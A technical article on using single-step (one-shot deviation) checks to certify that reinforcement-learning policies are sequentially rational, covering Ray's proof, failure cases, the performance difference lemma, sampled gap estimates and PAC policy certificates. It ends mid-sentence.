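# Certifying the sequential rationality of learned policies from single-step checks

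## Sequential rationality and the one-shot deviation principle

A plan is sequentially rational if, at every point where the agent might have to act, continuing with the plan is the best the agent could do given what it believes at that point. The idea comes from game theory and is closely related to dynamic programming, which solves long decision problems by breaking them into single steps. Checking sequential rationality directly is impractical for all but the smallest problems, because a plan of more than a few steps has an enormous number of alternatives. The one-shot deviation principle is a theorem that makes it unnecessary to check them all. Under conditions that most practical problems meet, if no change to a single action can improve a plan, then no combination of changes can improve it either.

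Economists use the principle to verify equilibria in bargaining and repeated games. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how to act, relies on the same fact under another name. The principle is especially attractive for learned behaviour because nobody can tell from a neural network's weights whether it would act well in a new situation.

### A robot with two decisions

Suppose a delivery robot starts the day at a depot. It can take a short job there for a reward of 2, which ends the day, or drive to a junction for no immediate reward. At the junction it can turn left, to a delivery worth 3, or right, to a delivery worth 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9.

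A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, specifies an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation the agent could face. "Take the short job" is not yet a policy because it doesn't specify what the robot would do at the junction. A policy must include that choice even if the robot never goes there. The robot has two decisions with two options each, so it has four policies that do not randomise.

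A history is everything that has happened so far, and a state is the part of it that matters for the future. If a second road led to the junction, the robot could arrive by either road and be in the same state, since the same deliveries would lie ahead. Reinforcement learning's standard model is the Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. In a finite process of this kind, an agent can do as well using only the current state as it could using the full history. The proof is in RL Theory's lecture notes, *The Fundamental Theorem*.

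The 0.9 is the discount factor. David Blackwell defined it in a 1962 abstract, reprinted in Celebratio Mathematica, as the number β, with 0 ≤ β < 1, for which a unit of income *n* days away is worth βⁿ today. The value of a state under a policy is the expected total discounted reward when the agent follows the policy from that state on. If the robot's policy is to drive out and turn left, the junction has a value of 3 and the depot has a value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7.

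A one-shot deviation changes the action at one decision point and follows the original policy everywhere else. The one-step gain at a state is the largest increase in value that a one-shot deviation there can bring. A policy is unimprovable if its one-step gain is zero at every state. For the robot the numbers come out like this:

| Policy | Value at depot | Value at junction | One-step gain at depot | One-step gain at junction |
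|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive out; left | 2.7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive out; right | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Short job; left | 2 | 3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Short job; right | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Under the policy in the bottom row, the robot takes the short job and is done, so the junction is an off-path state, one the policy never reaches. At the depot, changing only the decision there doesn't help, because driving out and then turning right is worth 0.9, while the short job is worth 2. A check of only the decisions the robot actually makes would therefore pass the policy. Yet the policy is poor even from the depot, where driving out and turning left would earn 0.7 more than the short job. Only a check that includes the junction finds the mistake, which is turning right there.

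Some off-path mistakes do not reduce the agent's payoff as long as it stays on its path. If the short job's reward were 5, "short job; right" would be optimal from the depot, but it would still fail sequential rationality, which requires the best continuation at every decision point. In *Rational Planning in Multistage Games*, Battigalli (2026) distinguishes sequential optimality, which covers all histories, from weak sequential optimality, which covers only the histories that the agent's own policy allows. He has a good reason for the weaker notion, since an outside observer can never distinguish two policies that differ only at histories the agent's own choices never reach. But even certifying weak sequential optimality with single-step checks requires checking the off-path states. The robot's policy in the bottom row passes the check at the only state it allows, yet it is not optimal there.

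### How much work the check saves

Checking one-shot deviations saves the robot little work, since it has two of them and three rival policies. With 16 binary decisions there are 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 pure policies (policies that do not randomise), so each has 65,535 rivals but only 16 one-shot deviations. This comparison comes from Game Theory 101's *The One-Shot Deviation Principle*. In general, *S* states with *A* actions each allow *A*<sup>*S*</sup> pure policies but only *S*(*A* − 1) one-shot deviations from any one of them. A problem with 100 states and four actions has about 1.6 × 10<sup>60</sup> policies and 300 deviations to check.

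Each of those 300 comparisons requires the current policy's value at the states one step ahead. For a problem of this size, a computer can easily find all these values at once by solving 100 linear equations.

### The theorem and its proof

In *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, the economist Debraj Ray assigns a return to every path through a possibly infinite decision tree. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any node, and unimprovable if no one-shot deviation has a higher expected return from any node. Every optimal policy is therefore unimprovable. Ray's theorem is that every unimprovable policy is also optimal if the returns satisfy two conditions, consistency and continuity. Ray credits the original formulation to Blackwell, whose 1965 paper *Discounted Dynamic Programming* dealt with discounted rewards that add up over time.

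Consistency means that if two paths are identical up to some node and diverge there, the agent ranks them the same way at the start as it does on reaching that node. Continuity means that events far enough in the future have little effect on the return. For any path and any positive margin, there is a number of steps after which nothing that happens can change the return by more than that margin.

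The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an unimprovable policy σ is not optimal. Then from some node *x*<sub>0</sub> the agent has a plan that is better by 2ε, for some ε > 0.

That plan may depart from σ infinitely often, so Ray first truncates it. By continuity, there is a number *N* such that any path that agrees with the better plan for its first *N* moves has a return at most ε below that plan's return. Suppose the agent follows the better plan for *N* moves and then returns to σ permanently. It loses at most ε of its advantage, so its return still exceeds that of σ by at least ε. The new plan differs from σ at only finitely many nodes, all among *x*<sub>0</sub> to *x*<sub>*N*−1</sub>.

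The last change is at *x*<sub>*N*−1</sub>. From that node on, the shortened plan differs from σ in only that action, so it is a one-shot deviation from σ. Since σ is unimprovable, restoring its action there does not lower the agent's payoff as measured at *x*<sub>*N*−1</sub>. By consistency, it does not lower the payoff as measured at *x*<sub>0</sub> either, because the plans with and without the change are identical until they reach *x*<sub>*N*−1</sub>. So a plan with one fewer change still beats σ.

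The change at *x*<sub>*N*−2</sub> is now the last one, so we can remove it by the same reasoning. We repeat this up the tree until only the change at *x*<sub>0</sub> remains. The plan still beats σ, so that change is a profitable one-shot deviation, which contradicts the assumption that σ has none.

The argument also gives a way to find the flaw. The robot's policy is "short job; right", and the better plan is "drive out; left". Undoing the plan's last change, so that the robot turns right again, lowers the value at the junction from 3 to 1, so turning left there is a profitable one-shot deviation. Undoing the changes in any profitable finite plan one at a time, starting from the last, eventually reaches a node like this.

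For finite problems, Battigalli gets the same result by induction on the number of remaining stages. At the last decision no later choices remain, so choosing the best action is the same as having the best continuation. If the two coincide for every continuation of up to *k* stages, they also coincide for *k* + 1 stages, because the best action now, followed by an optimal continuation, is optimal overall. When there is no last stage to start from, the proof needs something like Ray's truncation.

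Reinforcement learning has a third proof for finite Markov decision processes with a discount factor γ below 1. Write $v^\pi(s)$ for the value of state $s$ under policy π, $r_a(s)$ for the immediate reward of action $a$, and $P_a(s,s')$ for the probability that $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The one-step gain is zero at every state exactly when

$$v^\pi(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r_a(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_a(s,s')\, v^\pi(s') \Big\} \quad \text{for every } s.$$

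This is the Bellman optimality equation. The operation on the right multiplies the largest gap between any two value functions by at most γ, so it can leave only one function unchanged. The RL Theory notes prove that this function is the optimal value function. An unimprovable policy therefore has optimal values everywhere. Lecture slides from RPI (Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute) state the theorem that any policy that satisfies the equation is optimal.

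### Preferences that reverse

Consistency fails for an agent whose preferences change as a reward gets closer. Suppose an agent values a reward today in full and any later reward at half, regardless of the delay. On Monday it can decline a project and receive 4 immediately, or start the project. If it starts, on Tuesday it can quit and receive 6 immediately, or finish and receive 10 on Wednesday. On Monday, it values finishing at 5 and quitting at 3. On Tuesday, it still values finishing at 5 but values quitting at 6, so it now prefers to quit.

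The policy "decline on Monday, and quit on Tuesday if the project is under way" is unimprovable. On Monday, starting the project and then quitting is worth 3, less than the 4 from declining. On Tuesday, finishing is worth 5, less than the 6 from quitting. But starting and finishing is worth 5 on Monday, more than declining. Ray's proof fails at the step that undoes the last change, because going back from "finish" to "quit" is a gain by Tuesday's ranking but a loss by Monday's.

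Economists study such reversals as hyperbolic discounting, and Ray (2006) notes in *An Infinite Extensive Form* that they can be modeled as a game between the agent's successive selves. Battigalli's reading is similar. A policy that passes every single-step check is then a kind of equilibrium between these selves, in which the agent correctly predicts what she will do later. It amounts to full sequential optimality only when her preferences are consistent over time.

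Ties also cause a smaller problem. Ray's condition, as written, requires only that a path at least as good as another at the start also be at least as good at the node where they part. Suppose that, at the start, an agent values stopping at 1, continuing and then choosing *a* at 2, and continuing and then choosing *b* at 0, but that once it has continued, it is indifferent between *a* and *b*. This agent satisfies the condition, yet the policy of stopping, and choosing *b* if the later node is ever reached, passes every single-step check without being optimal. The rankings at the start and at the later node must therefore agree in both directions, including on ties. Discounted sums of rewards meet this requirement because the difference at the start between two paths that share their first *k* steps is γ<sup>*k*</sup> times their difference where they part.

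### Rewards that arrive only at infinity

Continuity fails if an agent can stop at every step for a payoff of 0, or continue, and gets 1 only by continuing forever. The policy "always stop" is unimprovable at every node, because continuing any finite number of times before stopping still yields 0, but an agent that follows it forgoes a payoff of 1. In Ray's version, which he calls "rather silly, but perfectly legitimate", the agent chooses *a* or *b* at every step, without end, and gets 1 only if it chooses *a* infinitely often. The policy "always *b*" is then unimprovable but not optimal.

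The proof fails here at its first step, because "continue forever" loses all of its advantage if it is cut short after any finite number of steps. There is therefore no finite list of changes to undo.

Discounting rules this out. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the discounted returns of two paths that agree for the first *N* steps differ by at most γ<sup>*N*</sup>/(1 − γ), which approaches zero as *N* grows. This bound falls below 0.01 after 66 steps when γ = 0.9 and after 917 steps when γ = 0.99. Tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps don't need discounting.

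### From one agent to several

In a game with several players, if we fix every player's policy except one, the other players' moves become part of the remaining player's environment. That player then faces a single-agent decision problem, so the theorem applies. Applying it to each player in turn gives the game-theoretic form of the principle.

The corresponding solution concept is subgame perfect equilibrium, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to the others', meaning that it earns the most against them, but only as judged from the start of the game. This allows empty threats. A firm may deter a competitor by threatening a ruinous price war that it would be foolish to carry out, and the threat is never tested as long as the competitor stays away. Bocconi University's textbook *Sequential Games* (2026) treats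 Nash equilibrium as unsatisfactory for games with a time order and also requires each player's policy to be sequentially optimal given correct expectations about the others. The price war threat fails this requirement at the off-path state where the competitor has entered.

Yildiz (2012), in *Single deviation-principle*, turns the theorem into a test. At each decision point, the test checks whether the player moving there can do better by changing only that action, with the other players' policies and the player's own actions everywhere else held fixed. He applies it to a bargaining game with no final round. Two players take turns proposing how to split one unit, each rejection delays the game by one round, and both discount by δ per round. In his candidate equilibrium, the proposer always keeps 1/(1 + δ) and offers δ/(1 + δ), and the other player accepts any offer of at least δ/(1 + δ)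 and rejects anything less.

A responder who rejects an offer makes the next proposal and keeps 1/(1 + δ), which is worth δ/(1 + δ) today. She is therefore right to accept offers of at least δ/(1 + δ) and reject smaller ones. A proposer who offers more than this gives money away, while one who offers less is rejected and receives δ/(1 + δ) a round later, worth δ<sup>2</sup>/(1 + δ) now. With δ = 0.9, that is about 0.43, against the 0.53 he could have kept. Because every round has the same structure, these checks prove the result at infinitely many decision points without listing them, including the responses to offers that neither player will ever make.

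The test checks each player separately, so it does not rule out a joint change of policy that would benefit both players. A policy that passes against these opponents may also do badly against others.

### Large games

In *Does Backwards Induction Imply Subgame Perfection?*, Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2015) studied when the principle holds in games with infinitely many actions, steps or players. They considered only games without chance and with perfect information, where each player sees all earlier moves. In their counterexample, two players with identical payoffs take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. Stopping at step *w* gives each player −1/*w* if *w* is odd and 1/*w* if *w* is even, and never stopping gives each player 1. Player 1 moves at odd steps and always continues, while player 2 moves at even steps and always stops.

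In this two-player version of the stop-or-continue problem, neither player gains by changing a single decision. If player 1 stopped, it would take a loss instead of a small gain. If player 2 waited one turn, it would get 1/(*w* + 2) instead of 1/*w*. So each player gets 1/2, although both would get 1 if player 2 never stopped.

The one-shot deviation principle can fail when the payoff jumps upwards at infinity, and Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove that only upward jumps cause this. The technical condition is lower semi-continuity, which requires that the payoff of an endless play not exceed the payoffs approached by plays that follow it for longer and longer. For an example of a harmless downward jump, suppose that stopping at step *t* pays *t*/(*t* + 1) and never stopping pays 0. "Always stop" fails the check because waiting one more step pays more, and "never stop" fails because stopping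 at once pays more. No policy passes, which is correct because this problem has no optimal policy.

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger also prove that the principle needs no continuity condition if each player moves only finitely often along every play. This covers every game with a finite horizon, even when a player has a continuum of actions, because the proof can then start from a player's last deviation. For infinite-horizon games, the older literature relied on "continuity at infinity", which is essentially Ray's condition with a single cut-off for all plays, but their theorem requires a weaker condition. Most learned policies are for tasks with a finite horizon or discounted, bounded rewards, where the principle clearly applies, so the weaker condition matters mainly for tasks whose goal has no deadline and no discounting.

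The discussion so far has assumed that players know what happened before each move. When they do not, the check also needs their beliefs. *The One-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality* (Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth) gives a weak consistency condition on beliefs under which the principle still holds. The check also requires the agent to remember its own earlier moves.

### Too many states, and values nobody knows

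The check for the robot at the depot takes a minute by hand. A neural policy, however, may take a camera image, a board position or a page of text as input, and even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2<sup>100</sup> possible forms, about 10<sup>30</sup>. It is a great improvement for the number of deviations to grow in proportion to the number of states rather than exponentially, but that does not help when nobody can list the states. Sampling states by running the policy misses the off-path states, which the theorem requires us to check.

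The theorem also compares exact values, which nobody has for a learned policy in a complicated environment. One can estimate them by simulating the policy many times from a state and averaging the results, or by training a second network to predict them, but either way the error may be larger than the gain one is looking for. A measured gain of 0.01 may therefore be noise, and a real gain may go undetected. Approximate versions of the theorem allow small gains, but only if a bound on them holds at every state, including those the policy has never visited.

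## Estimating one-step gains in reinforcement-learning policies

A learned policy will almost never have a one-step gain of exactly zero at every state, so it is more useful to ask how much a policy can lose in total when its one-step gains are small but positive. A short formula gives this maximum loss, but it is hard to apply.

Write $V^\pi(s)$ for the value of state $s$ under policy π, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following π afterwards. The advantage of an action is the difference between them:

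$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

The advantage $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is the expected gain from a one-shot deviation to $a$ at state $s$. The one-step gain at $s$, written $g(s)$, is the largest advantage of any action there. It is never negative, because $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over actions drawn from the policy, and the largest of several numbers is at least their average.

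### From single steps to the total loss

Suppose the agent follows some other policy π′ from a state $s_0$, and we want to know how much better it does than π. At each step $t$, compute

$$r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t).$$

This is the amount by which the step changed the agent's prospects, if π were to take over straight afterwards. Now multiply each of these amounts by γ<sup>*t*</sup> and add them up. Every value after the first appears twice with the same weight, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel except $-V^\pi(s_0)$. The total is the discounted reward that π′ earned, minus what π would have earned on average from the same start. Since $r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})$ is on average equal to $Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)$, each step contributes its advantage:

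$$V^{\pi'}(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Researchers call this the performance difference lemma and usually trace it to a 2002 paper by Sham Kakade and John Langford.

We can check this with the delivery robot. Under "short job; right", the depot has a value of 2 and the junction a value of 1. If the robot instead follows "drive out; left", driving out has an advantage of 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 and turning left has an advantage of 3 − 1 = 2. The discounted sum is −1.1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.7, which equals the difference between the two policies' values at the depot, 2.7 − 2.

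The advantages in the lemma are those of π, but π′ determines which states and actions enter the sum. Most of the difficulties below come from this.

An approximate version of the one-shot deviation principle follows. If the one-step gain is at most ε at every state, the expected gain at each step is also at most ε before discounting, so no other policy can beat π by more than ε + γε + γ<sup>2</sup>ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). In a task of *H* steps without discounting, the limit is *H*ε. Setting ε = 0 gives the exact theorem.

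These limits are tight. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and at each step one action gives a reward of 0.01, the other gives none, and the choice affects nothing else. A policy that always takes the unrewarded action has a one-step gain of 0.01 at every step and a total loss of exactly 100 × 0.01 = 1. A tester who dismissed gains of 0.01 as noise would pass this policy, even though it earns no reward. The loss is also 1 if the task never ends and γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.999, guaranteeing a total loss of at most 1 requires every gain to be at most 0.001, so longer horizons require more precise measurements.

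### Sampling the wrong states

Running the policy and averaging the estimated one-step gains over the states it visits proves very little, because the lemma requires the gains at the states a better policy would visit.

In a task with *n* successive choices, each between a right and a wrong action, a wrong choice ends the run with a reward of 0, while *n* right choices earn 1. If the policy under test always chooses wrongly, its value is 0 at every state. Switching to the right action at any state before the last gives a one-step gain of 0, because the policy then chooses wrongly at the next state. At the last state, the gain is 1.

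The policy never gets past the first choice, so its average gain over the states it visits is exactly 0, although no policy could do worse. The lemma still gives the right answer if we instead follow the optimal policy, which visits all *n* states, with advantages of 0, 0, …, 0 and 1.

Random play hardly helps, because a tester who chooses by flipping a coin reaches the last state with probability 2<sup>−(*n*−1)</sup>. For *n* = 20 that is about 2 in a million, and a million such runs would still have about a 15% chance of missing the flaw. But a tester who can place the agent directly in any of the task's 20 states will find the flaw within 20 checks, so the difficulty depends on whether the tester can reset the environment to a chosen state.

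A tester can use the lemma to compare the policy with one particular rival, such as a human expert. Averaging the policy's advantages over the expert's states and actions shows exactly how much better the expert is. This average does not bound how much better some third policy might be.

### Measuring the gain at every state

When the states are few enough to list, one can measure the gain at all of them. Ju and Lan (2024), in *Strongly-Polynomial Time and Validation Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods*, do this with what they call the advantage gap function. They work with costs, which the agent tries to minimise, and they allow for extra penalty terms on the policy. In terms of rewards and without the penalties, their function is simply the one-step gain $g(s)$. They prove that at every state

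$$g(s) \;\le\; V^*(s) - V^\pi(s) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\max_{s'} g(s'),$$

where $V^*$ is the value under an optimal policy. The upper bound is the one derived above. The lower bound holds because a one-shot deviation at $s$ already earns $g(s)$ more than the policy does, and an optimal policy earns at least as much as that. A loss can therefore be small at every state only if the gain is small at every state too.

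Theorists who study policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy in many small steps, usually prove a weaker result, that the loss is small on average over the states where an *optimal* policy spends its time. That would be enough for the *n*-choice task, but Ju and Lan use a two-state example to show that the loss at a particular state can still be large. In the bad state, the agent incurs a penalty of 1 and then always moves to the good state. In the good state, the better action leads back to the bad state with a small probability Δ, and the worse action leads back for certain. An optimal policy spends only a share Δ/(1 + Δ) of its time in the bad state. If we know only that the average loss is at most ε, the loss at the bad state could be as large as (1 + Δ)ε/Δ. With Δ = 0.0001 and ε = 0.01, that is about 100. If γ = 0.9, no policy can lose more than 10, so the guarantee is worthless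 there. Sequential rationality requires a good continuation from the bad state however rarely the agent visits it.

Ju and Lan also use the gap function in training, to set the step sizes of policy mirror descent. They prove that, for a fixed discount factor, this method finds an exactly optimal policy in a number of arithmetic operations polynomial in the size of the problem. They tested it on a 20 × 20 grid with one target and several traps, and on a small taxi task in which the agent must fetch and deliver a passenger. They considered an algorithm finished when the gap was zero up to rounding error or when two successive greedy policies coincided. Their method solved the grid in 18 to 24 iterations, depending on the discount factor. Two popular policy-gradient methods, REINFORCE and TRPO, had not solved it after 20,000, although TRPO needed only two or three iterations for the taxi task.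 A gap of zero proves optimality when, as here, the transition probabilities are known and every state is checked.

Ju and Lan offer two ways to estimate the gaps from samples. The online estimate reuses the training data, so it needs no new samples, but it describes the average of all the policies that training passed through. The offline estimate takes fresh samples for one fixed policy, which can come from any learning algorithm. In both cases the expected error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. The number of states enters the offline error bound only through its logarithm, but each "sample" in this result is an estimate for every state and every action at once, so the work still grows at least in proportion to the number of states.

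Ju and Lan's grid experiments show how sampling weakens the guarantee. The table gives the policy's true cost and the certified loss, which is the most by which the policy's cost could exceed the optimal cost. Each certified loss is the difference between the upper and lower bounds they report, with the sampled bounds averaged over ten runs.

| Discount factor | True cost of the policy | Certified loss, exact values | Certified loss, fresh samples added | Certified loss, training samples only |
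|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.17 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 0.95 | 7.63 | 0.29 | 1.03 | 1.73 |
| 0.99 | 25.04 | 4.28 | 16.02 | 29.75 |

At γ = 0.9 the sampled certificate is useful. At γ = 0.99 it shows only that a policy with a cost of about 25 is at most 16 above the optimum, while exact calculation shows that it is at most 4.3 above. The sampled bound is probably looser partly because the gap is a maximum over actions, and the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. The factor 1/(1 − γ) then multiplies the excess by 100. In such cases, Ju and Lan advise reporting only the policy's estimated performance, without the lower bound and therefore without a certificate.

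To tighten the bounds behind the sampled figures, Ju and Lan subtracted each state's own gap instead of the largest gap over all states. This shortcut raises the lower bound, sometimes possibly above the true optimal cost. They prove that this error shrinks as training continues, and the shortcut never produced an invalid bound in their online experiments. The sampled columns are therefore estimates, without the guarantees of the exact-value column. Ju and Lan also assumed a simulator that can generate transitions from any state, which avoids the reachability problem of the *n*-choice task.

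### When one can only average

If there are too many states to list, a tester has to sample some and average over them. How much the average proves depends on how well the sample covers the states that matter. In *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?*, Geist, Piot and Pietquin (2016) measure that coverage with a single number.

The operator $T_*$ takes a value function $v$ and returns, for each state, the best total available from choosing any action once and then receiving the values in $v$. The difference $T_*v - v$ is the Bellman residual. If $v$ is the exact value function of a policy $\pi$, the residual at $s$ is $\max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, which is the one-step gain.

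Suppose we care about starting states drawn from a distribution μ but measure gains at states drawn from another distribution ν. Let $d_*(s)$ be the discounted share of its time that an optimal policy, started from μ, spends in state $s$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\big[V^*(s) - V^\pi(s)\big] \;\le\; \frac{C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu}\big[g(s)\big], \qquad C = \max_s \frac{d_*(s)}{\nu(s)}.$$

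The proof applies the performance difference lemma with π′ set to an optimal policy, then changes the weights from $d_*$ to ν. *C*, called the concentrability coefficient, is 1 if the tester samples states in the same proportions as the optimal policy visits them. It is infinite if the tester never samples some state that the optimal policy visits.

In the undiscounted *n*-choice task with *n* = 20, *H* = 20 replaces 1/(1 − γ). An optimal policy makes a twentieth of its decisions at the last state, while coin-flipping makes about one in a million of its decisions there, so the coefficient is about 52,000. The average gain under coin-flipping is just under one in a million. Multiplying it by 20 and by the coefficient gives 1, which is exactly the true loss. An average gain that a tester would dismiss as zero is therefore compatible with the largest possible loss. If the tester samples only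 the states that the policy reaches, the coefficient is infinite, and no average gain, however small, bounds the loss.

*C* depends on where an optimal policy goes, which the tester does not know. If the tester samples all states equally often, *C* is at most the number of states whatever the optimal policy does, but that number is enormous for a neural policy.

Geist and colleagues also tested training a policy to minimise its average one-step gain instead of maximising its average value, the usual objective. They used random decision problems with 30 states and four actions, in which each action leads to one of two next states and only a tenth of the states have a reward. They computed all gradients exactly, so there was no sampling noise. With starting states spread uniformly, training on value reduced the loss more effectively, and the loss often fell while the average gain rose.

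The *n*-choice task helps show why. Suppose we repair the always-wrong policy one state at a time, starting from the last. Each repair lets the agent succeed from one more state, so the average loss over all starting states falls steadily. But the gain of 1 moves back to the previous state, so the average gain stays at 1/*n* and doesn't reflect this progress until the final repair brings it to 0.

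In their most informative experiment, Geist and colleagues started every run from the same state and varied the mixture of states used in training so that *C* ranged from 1 to 25. Training on value did equally well at every *C*. Training on the gain matched it only at *C* = 1 and got worse as *C* grew, until it no longer improved on the initial policy, even though it consistently reached lower gains than training on value did. Even the largest coefficient tested, 25, is tiny compared with the 52,000 above.

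The experiment is good evidence against treating a low average as a sign of quality, and the effect appeared in problems with only 30 states. But the experiment compares training objectives, so it does not show that measuring gains is useless for checking a finished policy. The bound is still valid, so a small gain at every state still limits the loss.

### Gains computed from learned values

Everything so far has used the policy's exact values or unbiased estimates of them. In practice a neural network often supplies the values, having learned them from data. Its designers cannot compare its output with the truth, so they look at whether it is consistent with itself. For a learned function $Q$, the Bellman error at a state and action is

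$$Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the policy takes there. Despite the similar name, this is a different quantity from the residual in the previous subsection. The residual takes correct values and asks whether the policy could do better, while the Bellman error takes the policy as given and asks whether the values are correct.

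*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows that a small Bellman error is weak evidence of correct values. If Δ is the learned value minus the true value, the Bellman error equals Δ at the current step minus γ times the expected Δ at the next step, so errors in the same direction largely cancel. If every learned value is too high by 100 and γ = 0.99, the Bellman error is only 1. If the learned values are off by 1 in random directions, the average size of the Bellman error is also 1. With this γ, an average Bellman error of 1 can occur with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

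A constant offset does not affect the one-step gain, because the gain is a difference between two values in the same state and the offset cancels. Missing data is a worse problem. In an example from Fujimoto and colleagues, all rewards are zero and the data contains a single transition, from one state to another. For any *C*, a network that assigns *C* to the first state and *C*/γ to the second has zero Bellman error on the data, but its value for the first state is wrong by *C*.

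They looked for the same effect in five simulated robots, including a two-legged walker and a humanoid. They evaluated an expert policy using data generated by the expert itself or by increasingly noisy versions of it. One algorithm minimised the Bellman error directly. Another, fitted Q-evaluation, repeatedly trained the network towards targets computed from an earlier, frozen copy of itself, so training could not reduce the error by shifting the targets.

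For the HalfCheetah robot, direct minimisation on the expert's own data gave a mean squared Bellman error of 0.96 and a value error of 3% of the average true value. On the noisiest data, the Bellman error fell to 0.09 but the value error rose to 50%. Fitted Q-evaluation had a Bellman error of 144 on the same data and a value error of 25%. The contrast was greater for the humanoid, where direct minimisation had a Bellman error of 0.07 and a value error of 63%, while fitted Q-evaluation had a Bellman error of 484 and a value error of 10%. The simulations contained no randomness, so the well-known bias that randomness introduces into Bellman errors cannot explain these results.

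Fujimoto and colleagues did find that the Bellman error correlated strongly with the value error when they compared functions from the same algorithm on the expert's own data. But this result is of little help in estimating one-step gains, because computing a gain requires the value of actions that the policy does *not* take. Data from running a deterministic policy contains no such actions, so the network has to extrapolate their values, and the check depends on those values being accurate.

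If the Bellman error is small at *every* state and action, the policy's loss can be bounded. Suppose the error is never larger than *b*, and the policy always takes the action with the highest learned value. Now change the reward at each state and action by the Bellman error there, so that the learned values are exactly right. In this modified task the policy is unimprovable and therefore optimal. Changing every reward by at most *b* changes the value of any policy by at most *b*/(1 − γ), so in the real task the policy loses at most 2*b*/(1 − γ), which is 2 when *b* = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. This guarantee does not hold if the error is bounded only at the states and actions in a dataset. Bounding it over continuous states requires methods like those used for neural controllers.

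### How much data a guarantee needs

A guarantee from samples can at best hold with high probability. The standard form is "probably approximately correct", or PAC: with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy is within ε of optimal. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, surveys what such guarantees cost. For a task with *S* states, *A* actions and *H* steps per episode, and no further structure to exploit, the number of episodes that a learner needs in the worst case is, up to constants and logarithms,

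$$\frac{S A H^3}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The earlier problem with 100 states and four actions had only 300 one-shot deviations to check, but with 20 steps and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 320 million episodes. Doubling the number of states doubles this figure, so the 2<sup>100</sup> possible images of the previous section would require far too many episodes. The formula is for learning a good policy, and checking a given one may be easier. But without prior knowledge, the number of episodes a tester needs still depends on *S*, because a single action in a single state may lead to a large reward that data from other states and actions would not reveal.

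Assuming structure allows the number of states to be replaced with a smaller quantity. For example, if rewards and transition probabilities are linear in *d* known features, *d*<sup>3</sup> replaces the factor *SA*, but there is one more factor of *H*. Steier warns against applying such results to the features of an arbitrary deep network, which will generally violate the assumption. The guarantee then no longer holds, even though it looks as precise as before. When the learner cannot collect new data, the coefficient for mismatched states also appears again. If it is infinite, no amount of data is enough without further assumptions.

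A user can learn little from these worst-case figures about the particular policy that training produced. Christoph Dann and colleagues proposed policy certificates to address this. As Steier describes them, the learning algorithm uses the data so far to give, with each episode, a bound on how far its current policy may be from optimal. Users can watch the bound during training and deploy the policy once the bound falls below their tolerance. One way to get such a bound is to subtract a pessimistic estimate of the current policy's value from an optimistic estimate of the best possible value. Both estimates must hold with high probability, and the difference shrinks as data accumulates.

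This is probably the most practical kind of guarantee for small tasks, because a user doesn't have to trust that learning has gone well. If the algorithm has not explored enough, the optimistic estimate stays high and so does the certificate. In the *n*-choice task, an algorithm that had never reached the last state could not rule out a reward there, so it could not certify the always-wrong policy. But a bound on the loss from the start of an episode does not certify sequential rationality. If the delivery robot's short job gave a reward of 5, even a bound of zero at the depot would not reveal a wrong turn at the junction.

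### A measure based on optimal values

*Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qian, Storkey and He, 2026) defines an action as perfectly rational if it has the highest value under $Q^*$, the value of taking an action and behaving *optimally* afterwards. The "rational value loss" of any other action is how far its $Q^*$ is below the highest value. A policy's "expected rational value risk" is the sum of its expected losses over the states it visits after deployment.

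The one-step gain assumes that the agent follows its own policy after the deviation, mistakes included, while the proposed measure, rational value loss, assumes that it makes no further mistakes. In the *n*-choice task, the always-wrong policy has a one-step gain of 0 at the first state, because a right choice there would only lead to a later error. Its rational value loss at the same state is 1, because a right choice followed by optimal play earns 1. Rational value loss therefore reveals the flaw in the first decision, at a state that the policy visits.

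Qian and colleagues define rationality using $Q^*$, which already includes the future rewards from acting optimally. Their definition therefore takes the global, long-term view that they set aside in favor of a "local and immediate" one. If the agent could in principle choose the best action in every state, the rational value losses along its path sum to exactly $V^* - V^\pi$ at the start. This follows from the performance difference lemma, applied to the advantages of an optimal policy in the states visited by the policy under test. The expected rational value risk is then the ordinary loss relative to an optimal policy.

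The measure therefore requires no sampling of unvisited states, but it does require $Q^*$, and anyone who knows $Q^*$ can already take the best action every time. The main difficulty is now finding these values rather than choosing which states to check. The measure also gives a perfect score to any policy that is optimal from the start state, even one that would act badly in states it never reaches, so it assesses a weaker property than sequential rationality.

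What is new is the treatment of deployment. Qian and colleagues split the gap between the risk in deployment and its average in training into two parts. One comes from changes in the environment, and they bound it by the distance between the training and deployment environments. The other comes from learning on a limited number of episodes. The bound on this second part includes the term

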